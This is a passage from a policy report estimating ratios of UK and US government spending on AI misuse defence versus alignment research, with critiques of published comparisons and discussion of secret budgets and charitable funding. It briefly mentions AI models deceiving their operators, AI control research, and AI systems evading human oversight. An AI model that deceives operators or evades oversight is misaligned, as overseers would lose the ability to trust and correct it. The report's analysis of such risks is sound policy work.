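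The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit that Koopman reported on Budget day gives an upper limit only if all of its work on uncontrolled AI counts as alignment spending, which is generous for an incident-response unit. A then becomes £40 million, and M rises to £319 million because the Budget also included £24 million for cyber security in public services. If AISI spent everything on alignment, the ratio would be 319 / (40 + 120), or about 2. If AISI spent everything on misuse, it would be (319 + 120) / 40, or about 11.

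The government may announce more money that counts as alignment spending. On 12 October the Cabinet Office promised details "in the coming months" of its support for AI verification, a new field for checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. It did not give a sum.

### The UK's annual ratio

A package of new money shows only part of a government's spending, because it leaves out programmes already running. The annualised figures allow a fuller comparison.

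Under the strict definition, M is the £17.6 million a year that ARIA's cyber projects will cost if they keep to schedule. A is about £10 million, half from ARIA's tools for proofs and half from the UK public money in the Alignment Project. E is AISI's existing £66 million, of which about £24 million goes to misuse and £18 million to alignment if all its research areas cost the same. This gives:

R = (17.6 + 24) / (10 + 18) ≈ 1.5

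The ratio would be about 2.1 if AISI's alignment spending were £10 million, the low end of its estimated range, and about 1 if it were £30 million, the high end. The UK may therefore be spending similar amounts on alignment research and on defences aimed specifically at AI misuse.

A few small programmes could still change this result. One is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, companies and allied intelligence agencies to counter AI threats to cyber security. It was due to receive £8 million of initial government funding, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’*. Counting all of that in a single year would raise the ratio to about 1.8.

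A broader definition includes the biological and cyber programmes from the October package. Spread over three years, they add about £98 million a year to misuse defence, while AISI's budget rises by £40 million a year. If AISI's budget is split in the same proportions as before, the annual ratio of misuse defence to alignment spending is about 4. This is much lower than the 10.3 for the package alone because the broader figure includes the alignment research AISI and ARIA were already funding.

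Adding the £210 million cyber plan and the £90 million from the security minister's speech, also over three years, would raise the ratio to about 6.5. A definition that includes all general defence would give a higher ratio still, because this figure leaves out the UK's regular health and cyber budgets.

### The American ratio under three definitions

For the United States, E is CAISI's $15 million. The calculations below assume that CAISI spends half of this on misuse and a tenth on alignment. These shares are illustrative but fit the tasks in NIST's budget request. A is the $1.4 million a year from NSF's grants. Alignment spending is therefore $1.4 million + $1.5 million = $2.9 million in every row.

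| What M includes | M | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: DNA screening standards | $5 million | 4.3 |
| With AI-enabled cyber tools: also the AI Cyber Challenge | $20.5 million | 9.7 |
| With the main health accounts: also BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile | About $2.8 billion | About 980 |
| With all biodefence: the 2014 federal total instead of the three accounts | About $6.7 billion | About 2,300 |

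The $5 million figure in the strict result comes from a bill that Congress has not passed. It stands in for the cost of NIST's existing screening work, which is unpublished. Setting the figure to zero would lower the ratio from 4.3 to 2.6.

Including the AI Cyber Challenge roughly doubles the strict ratio. The challenge ended in August 2025, so the ratio of 9.7 applies to the period when it was still running and would overstate the gap in 2026. NSF's awards also date from an earlier period. Its programme probably awarded no new money for alignment in fiscal 2026, although researchers were still spending their existing grants.

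Sell and Watson's $6.69 billion total is old and covers all biodefence, but if only a tenth of it counted as spending on AI misuse defences, that would still be about 240 times the spending on alignment research.

### Which choice changes the result most

For the United States, the ratio depends most on whether general defence is counted. Moving from AI-enabled cyber tools to all biodefence multiplies the ratio by about 240. Counting cyber defence by adding CISA's budget instead of biodefence would have a similar effect, giving a ratio of about 900.

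The uncertainty about CAISI's work affects the ratio much less. The strict ratio would fall from 4.3 to 2.4 if CAISI spent a quarter of its budget on alignment, and rise to 8.9 if it spent nothing on alignment. Using the $10 million appropriation without the loan would change the ratio only from 4.3 to 4.2, because both sides would shrink by almost the same proportion.

AI Forge is the largest uncertainty in the estimate of alignment spending. If DARPA spent $10 million a year on the programme's alignment challenges, the strict ratio of misuse to alignment spending would be about 1, meaning there would be almost no gap. With all biodefence included, the ratio would still be about 520.

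The British results are more sensitive to how AISI divides its spending, which is unpublished. Counting the October package's defence programmes raises its ratio about eightfold, from 1.3 to 10.3. Assuming that AISI spends a quarter of the new money on alignment, rather than all of it, raises the ratio nearly fivefold. The government could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing AISI's spending by research area.

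Adding general defence to only one side is also a problem, because a vaccine protects equally well against misuse and loss of control. If an analyst counted programmes by their effects and added all biodefence to both sides, the American ratio would be almost exactly 1. Readers could learn very little about alignment research from that ratio, because such research would make up less than a thousandth of its side. But the calculation does show that the largest ratios depend on counting a shared benefit as misuse defence alone.

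### Comparing single programmes

The gap is much smaller between individual programmes. The AI Cyber Challenge offered about $15.5 million a year in prizes, almost the same as CAISI's $15 million for 2026. In the UK, ARIA's cyber projects should cost about £17.6 million a year, and AISI's alignment work costs an estimated £18 million.

The AI Cyber Challenge and CAISI are similar in annual spending, but CAISI's budget is not devoted solely to alignment. If a tenth of it goes to alignment, the AI Cyber Challenge was ten times as large as CAISI's alignment work, a difference of about $14 million a year. The gap reaches billions of dollars only when the comparison includes agencies that would still have most of their current duties if AI did not exist.

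The definition of misuse spending affects what it would cost to close the gap. To match American misuse spending under the strict definition, $12.5 million, the US government would need to spend another $9.6 million a year on alignment research. To match a total that includes all biodefence, it would need about $6.7 billion, roughly 180 times the estimated annual British spending on alignment.

### The claim of $800 billion against $0.1 billion

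The largest published gap comes from comparing alignment spending with the entire US military budget. *A better statement on AI risk*, a forum post proposing an open letter for experts to sign, asked why the United States spent $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on "AI alignment/safety". In the next version, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee used these figures to demand that the two budgets reflect consistent beliefs about risk.

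Lee's $800 billion is rounded from the $820 billion Lee cites for total US military spending in 2024. For the $0.1 billion, Lee cites the $10 million budget of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and a 2023 estimate that worldwide AI safety funding was between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion.

The comparison therefore combines one country's military budget with the low end of a global estimate. For the US government alone, "less than $0.1 billion" is correct but very loose. Dividing $800 billion by $0.1 billion gives Lee's ratio of 8,000. The ratio would be 80,000 with the safety institute's $10 million, and about 280,000 with the $2.9 million estimate for American alignment research.

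None of these ratios compares misuse defence with alignment research. The military budget pays for soldiers, ships and aircraft, and very little of it relates to AI misuse. The AI Cyber Challenge's annual prize money was about 0.002% of $800 billion.

Lee argues from these figures that anyone who accepts an 8,000-fold difference in spending must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills one person in ten. Dividing 8% by 8,000 gives an AI risk of 0.001%. In the surveys Lee cites, the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, put the chance of such an AI catastrophe at 2.1%. The median AI expert put it between 5% and 12%.

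The letter adds that a sceptic would need to be 99.95% certain that further study would not convince them the risk was 2%. Even a 0.05% chance of being convinced would contribute 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%, to their estimate.

This arithmetic is sound, but the inference from budgets to beliefs about risk is weaker. Budgets should be proportional to risks only if an extra 1% of spending reduces each risk by the same proportion. Lee accepts that the argument needs something like this assumption and defends it by appealing to uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that spending 10% more would cut AI risk by 10%, the expected reduction is at least 5%, which is still close to the military figure.

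Several readers disagreed. One replied that a government need only believe that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to its goals, which include pleasing voters and preserving the status quo. Another wrote that nobody knew what to buy, and that only "concrete plans translate into a budget". Lee answered that if a country's enemies had built drone swarms that defeat every known defence, its generals would keep looking for a defence and would not cut the military budget by a factor of 100.

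The drone example is a persuasive case for funding research without a proven solution, but it does not establish how much to spend. Applying Lee's proportional rule literally to the superforecasters' 2.1% would imply alignment spending of about $210 billion a year. The Alignment Project turned away more than 700 applicants, which suggests that researchers could use tens of millions of pounds more, but there is no comparable evidence that they could use hundreds of billions.

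### The estimate of $850 million for AI evaluation

In arguing for a larger CAISI, the US AI evaluation centre, IFP estimated that its budget would be $850 million a year if it received the same share of the total government budget as AISI does in the UK. This is a hypothetical budget for an institute that works on both misuse and loss of control, not an estimate of alignment spending or of how much CAISI needs.

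The estimate also looks high. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, so a result of $850 million requires the American budget to be almost ten times the British one. US federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and UK public spending is about £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion), so the American budget is about four times as large and the equivalent spending would be roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget or a larger sum for AISI.

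Either result is far above CAISI's $15 million, so IFP's general point still holds after the correction. But a fraction of government spending is only one possible standard. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, and a country with four times the budget does not need to test each model four times.

IFP's own estimate of need avoids this problem because its researchers started from the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given CAISI. They estimated the staff needed for each task, at about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads, then added money for support staff, contractors and computing. They estimated that a centre able to do all the tasks would need $84 million a year, and a minimal one would need $26 million, close to the $27 million in the President's request for 2027.

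Very little of the $84 million would go to alignment research. IFP puts collaboration on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack under the task of bringing AI expertise into government. That whole task, which also includes recruitment and hackathons, would cost $3.5 million before shared overheads, about 4% of the total. The minimal centre would be too small to work with DARPA on such research.

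If CAISI received $84 million, spent half of it on misuse and spent the full $3.5 million on alignment, the strict American spending ratio would rise from 4.3 to about 9.6, even though CAISI's alignment spending would have more than doubled. A government judged only by this ratio can therefore appear to care less about alignment research while increasing its support for it.

### Rankings of safety institutes

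Comparisons between countries' safety institutes have often mixed total funding with annual amounts. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) argued that the American institute had less announced funding than those of the UK, the European Union, Canada and Singapore. It compared all the funding each had announced by then, which was at most $10 million for the United States.

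The advocacy group acknowledged that the sums covered different periods. It wrote that annualising them would move American funding from last place to "middling at best". It assumed that the European Union's initial budget covered five years, since the EU had not given a period.

The size of the gap can depend on the period used. The Canadian institute's total of C$50 million is several times the American US$10 million, but its annual average of C$10 million is less than US$10 million because a Canadian dollar is worth less than an American one.

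The Center for AI Policy also compared the institutes' budgets with private investment in AI, which is much higher in the United States than in the other countries. By that measure, American funding looks especially low. This comparison makes sense if governments with larger AI industries should do more testing, but it still covers mixed programmes, so a country could rank first while spending nothing on alignment research.

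## What public figures leave out and whether they reveal priorities

Neither government publishes all of its relevant spending. Classified budgets probably include more misuse defence than alignment research, while university grants without a safety label may include a significant amount of alignment research. Even with complete figures, a small alignment budget would be weak evidence of low concern about alignment, because the two kinds of work differ in cost and in who else funds them.

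### Classified budgets

The United States divides its intelligence spending between a national programme, which pays for agencies such as the CIA, and a military one. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the national programme in fiscal 2027, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the request for the military programme as $50.0 billion. ODNI publishes nothing else about the national programme except unclassified appropriations, and the Department of War keeps all other details of the military programme secret.

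A year earlier the military request was $33.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Outsiders can see that the request rose by $16.4 billion, or almost half, but not whether any of the increase is for AI.

Britain's main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, together spent £5.2 billion in 2024-25, about 7% more than the year before. The UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025) omits the usual breakdown by activity for national security reasons, although the state auditor and a committee of parliamentarians can see more. The government discloses £118 million for a portfolio of cyber and technology projects that the Cabinet Office manages, but gives no figure for AI.

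Even a tiny share of these sums would change the comparison. If one-thousandth of the American request, or $132 million, paid for defences against AI misuse, the strict US spending ratio would rise from about 4 to 50. If another $13 million paid for secret alignment research, the ratio would fall to about 9.

Misuse defence probably receives more of the hidden money than alignment research does, because intelligence agencies mainly watch people, such as foreign spies, terrorists and hackers, and need to know what they can do with AI. Tests for weapons risks also involve secrets, while alignment researchers usually benefit from publishing because outsiders can then find errors in a proof or repeat an experiment. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so spending on some of the country's best-known cyber defence work is probably in the secret accounts.

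Secret budgets may also pay for alignment research, because agencies use AI themselves and need it to follow orders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. An agency that uses their models for secret work has good reason to test whether the models deceive their operators, and to hide the results from enemies who could exploit any faults. Agencies may also spend much of their AI money on gathering intelligence or breaking into foreign networks, which is neither misuse defence nor alignment research.

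### Staff time and unlabelled research

Some spending is hard to trace even when it isn't secret. If a police analyst spends three months on AI-enabled fraud, the force pays the salary from its general budget. Alignment spending is also hard to trace, because the AI Security Institute gives Alignment Project researchers regular advice from its own staff as well as grants. If each of the 60 projects took up a tenth of one adviser's time, the institute would be providing the equivalent of six full-time advisers, and their pay would not appear in the Alignment Project's £27 million.

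Research grants are a larger gap in the public figures. American agencies have no standard label for AI safety, and they report poorly on AI research in general. SCSP (2024), a think tank concerned with technological competition, put federal spending on AI research at about $3 billion a year. It counted more than 200 programmes but found no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress had authorised and appropriated for them.

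The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated a breakdown of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI spending that public figures leave out. Its researchers searched the NSF's database of computing grants for AI-related terms, drew a random sample of 100 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, and sorted them by hand by purpose, using their titles and abstracts. They estimated that 10% to 15% of the AI money supported "trustworthy" AI. About 6% of the AI money went to robustness and safety and about 2% to interpretability, while the rest of the trustworthy AI share went to fairness and privacy. Programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI made up only about $20 million of nearly $800 million a year, or 2.5%, so a search for such programmes would have missed most of the relevant grants.

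The estimate of $2.9 million a year for American alignment research has this weakness because the only NSF grants it includes are from the dedicated safety programme. If the old shares still held across the NSF, robustness and interpretability would account for about $50 million of the $630 million it reported for AI in fiscal 2026. Most of this would not be alignment research. One of the federation's examples of interpretability is a project to identify which CV features raise an applicant's score in a hiring algorithm. But if even a tenth of the $50 million were alignment research, the American total would nearly triple and the strict ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 1.6.

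### Would purpose tags help?

Governments that give climate aid have faced a similar problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks donors to mark each aid project according to whether climate is its principal objective, a significant secondary one, or not an objective at all. Anyone can then add up the spending on projects marked as having a climate objective, whichever ministry paid for them.

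However, donors tag their own projects and have an incentive to tag generously. When Axel and Katharina Michaelowa compared climate tags with project descriptions in 2011, they found that donors had often tagged projects that had little to do with climate. Reuters reported in 2023 that governments' climate finance declarations to the United Nations included Italian support for chocolate and ice cream shops in Asia, and Japanese support for a coal power station in Bangladesh. For projects with climate as a secondary objective, some donors have counted the full cost and others only 40%.

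The same disagreement would matter for AI. Suppose the US government listed misuse defence and alignment as secondary objectives of CAISI's $15 million. Counting the full amount on both sides would give a strict ratio of 1.2, and counting 40% would give 1.5. American spending would look almost balanced, although CAISI has no documented spending on alignment.

Reporting what percentage of a programme's money goes to each purpose would work better than tagging the programme. An independent body could check a sample of each agency's figures against the project descriptions, much as the Federation of American Scientists did. AISI could report these percentages for its eleven research areas at little cost. No such system would reveal what intelligence agencies spend.

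### The argument that governments fund what they fear

Spending far more on misuse defence than on alignment research shows that ministers are more worried about misuse only under certain assumptions. A given sum has to buy about as much protection against either danger, and researchers have to be able to use it. It also matters whether someone else is already funding the work, and whether the government could achieve the same result more cheaply by passing a law.

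### Do the two kinds of work cost the same?

Biological defence requires secure laboratories, clinical trials and stockpiles of medicines that expire. An alignment researcher may need little more than a salary and a computing budget. A government equally worried about biological threats and misaligned AI could therefore spend much more on biological defence. The $980 million that Congress gave the Strategic National Stockpile in fiscal 2024 would pay for 2,800 technical staff at the cost per employee that IFP assumed for CAISI. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, according to The Counterfactual, a blog on AI policy.

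Alignment research is becoming expensive too. Resolution, a non-profit launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory, plans to automate much of its research with AI, which takes a lot of computing. It expects to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. If the early work succeeds, it will seek at least ten times as much.

Differences in cost can explain part of the spending gap between a vaccine stockpile and a research grant, but much less of a gap between two research programmes. AISI's misuse and alignment teams both need researchers and computing power, so the unpublished division of money between them would be better evidence of priorities than any national total.

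### A shortage of projects or a shortage of people?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) turned away more than 700 applicants to the Alignment Project, which is evidence against another possible explanation for low spending, that officials cannot find enough good projects. The successful applicants included people from outside the usual field. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes work by economists at Yale and MIT on how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour. Funding can therefore bring new researchers into alignment as well as support those already working on it.

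Resolution says that one obstacle to spending money on alignment is a shortage of senior researchers who could help found new teams, and acknowledges that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse. The Counterfactual argues that the field could not absorb billions of dollars in research funding. It estimates that only 30 to 60 people decide on AI safety grants, and reports that three of them distributed $140 million in a year for Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder.

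In 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, called for about $40 million of safety proposals, partly to find out how much demand there was. It has since expanded rapidly. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI work writes that the charity committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, even though there are more promising projects than people to do them. Since one charity could commit that much, the shortage of people cannot explain why the United States spends only about $3 million on alignment, though it may well explain why no government spends billions.

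Governments also struggle to retain staff. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is leading Resolution, and several members of the institute's alignment team are joining him. That team ran the Alignment Project, so their departure may help explain why AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026. If so, the lack of a second round reflects staffing more than ministers' interest in the subject.

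### What companies and charities already pay

Officials may see less need to fund alignment research because others already do. Coefficient Giving's own figures show how quickly charitable funding has grown.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

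Other donors add considerably to this. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists charitable funders whose AI safety giving totals about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The largest new entry for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI programme also covers biosecurity and cyber security.

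"AI safety" is also much broader than alignment. Transformer counted only about $12 million in Open Philanthropy funding for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, or 7% of the $168 million in the table. The rest includes security work and efforts to bring more people into the field.

Alignment grants have since become much larger. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. If Resolution spent its guaranteed money over three years, the two grants would together provide about $71 million a year, compared with the estimated $40 million a year that the British and American governments together spend on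 alignment.

Companies' spending is harder to estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that meant 300 people at AI companies, each paid $500,000 to $1 million a year (The Counterfactual's range for senior researchers there), their salaries would total $150 million to $300 million a year, before computing costs. Some of those people work on misuse, and many are presumably not senior, so the figure for alignment salaries could be much lower. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measures companies' publications instead, but its author doubts they are a good guide to effort.

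A small public budget for alignment research is weaker evidence of a lack of concern when private funders also support the work, but companies and charities pay for misuse defence too. DNA suppliers, for example, bear most of the cost of screening orders, and businesses buy their own cyber security. A fair comparison would have to include private spending on both.

Coefficient Giving's priorities are nearly the reverse of the governments'. In 2025 it committed more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. This is consistent with governments leaving alignment to charities, but also with charities making up for governments' neglect. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since Coefficient Giving says it looks for important problems that others have neglected.

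Company research also cannot fully replace public research. Resolution's founders believe that safety work at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. They chose to stay independent so they could warn the public more freely if they found that alignment was too difficult.

### Acting through law

A law can cost taxpayers little and still change how companies behave. The Counterfactual argues that AI companies can ignore even successful alignment research unless legislation requires them to use it. A government that agreed might spend very little on research even if it considered loss of control its most serious problem.

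The European Union may be an example, since the Future of Life Institute describes it as a leader in AI safety regulation but the EU's spending on alignment is unknown. But regulation has not ensured that European companies do well on safety. Mistral, the EU's leading AI company, came last in the institute's rankings.

Governments also regulate misuse, so counting laws as well as spending would not necessarily make them look more concerned about alignment. In the United States, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily to let CAISI test their models. Counting laws therefore does little to change the impression that the US government puts misuse first. It might change the impression more in Britain, where ministers are considering stronger legal protection for essential services against AI systems that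 evade human oversight.

### Levels and changes

The American biodefence accounts are large mainly because of decisions Congress made before modern AI existed. Renewing an old account takes much less deliberation than creating or closing one, so recent changes are a better guide to what the current government wants.

| Programme | Recent change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| UK October package | £295 million for biology and cyber, £120 million for AISI | Mainly towards general defence |
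| ARIA | Redirected much of Safeguarded AI to cyber security | Towards misuse defence |
| Alignment Project | Second round unlikely in 2026 | Away from alignment grants |
| NSF safety grants | No new round after fiscal 2024 | Away from alignment grants |
| AI Forge | New programme in 2026 | Towards alignment for military AI |
| CAISI | White House requested $16 million more for 2027 | Mainly towards misuse testing |
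| CISA | Congress cut $268 million in 2026 | Away from general cyber defence |

The British changes mostly favour defence against attackers and disease, though AISI's budget is growing too. The American changes are less consistent. The government has been cutting its main civilian cyber agency while starting an alignment programme at the Pentagon. Comparing total budgets would miss these changes in both countries.

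Changes in spending can also be misleading evidence of priorities. NSF planned from the start to make awards in only two fiscal years, so when its safety programme ended, it was declining to renew the programme rather than cutting an existing commitment. Proposals can also be reversed within a year or two. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* pointed out that the administration had proposed cuts affecting NIST and CAISI even though its own AI Action Plan relied on both. But for fiscal 2027, the White House asked to more than double CAISI's budget.

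### Which conclusions survive

Public spending figures do not show that the United States fears misuse hundreds or thousands of times more than loss of control, because ratios that large depend on counting expensive accounts that Congress created for other reasons.

Britain's October 2026 funding package is good evidence of what the government chose to fund, but much weaker evidence of which danger it considers worse. Ministers were allocating new money and could have put more of it into alignment, but they gave more to biological and cyber defence, however AISI divides its increase. Some of the difference may reflect the higher cost of those defences, and ministers may be relying on law to deal with loss of control.

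The US government also openly funds very little alignment research, and a lack of projects does not explain why. Officials may be content to leave the work to charities and companies, or they may not consider it important, and their budgets do not show which. Secret programmes and unlabelled grants could make the true total several times larger than $2.9 million, but it would probably still be much less than one charity now gives.
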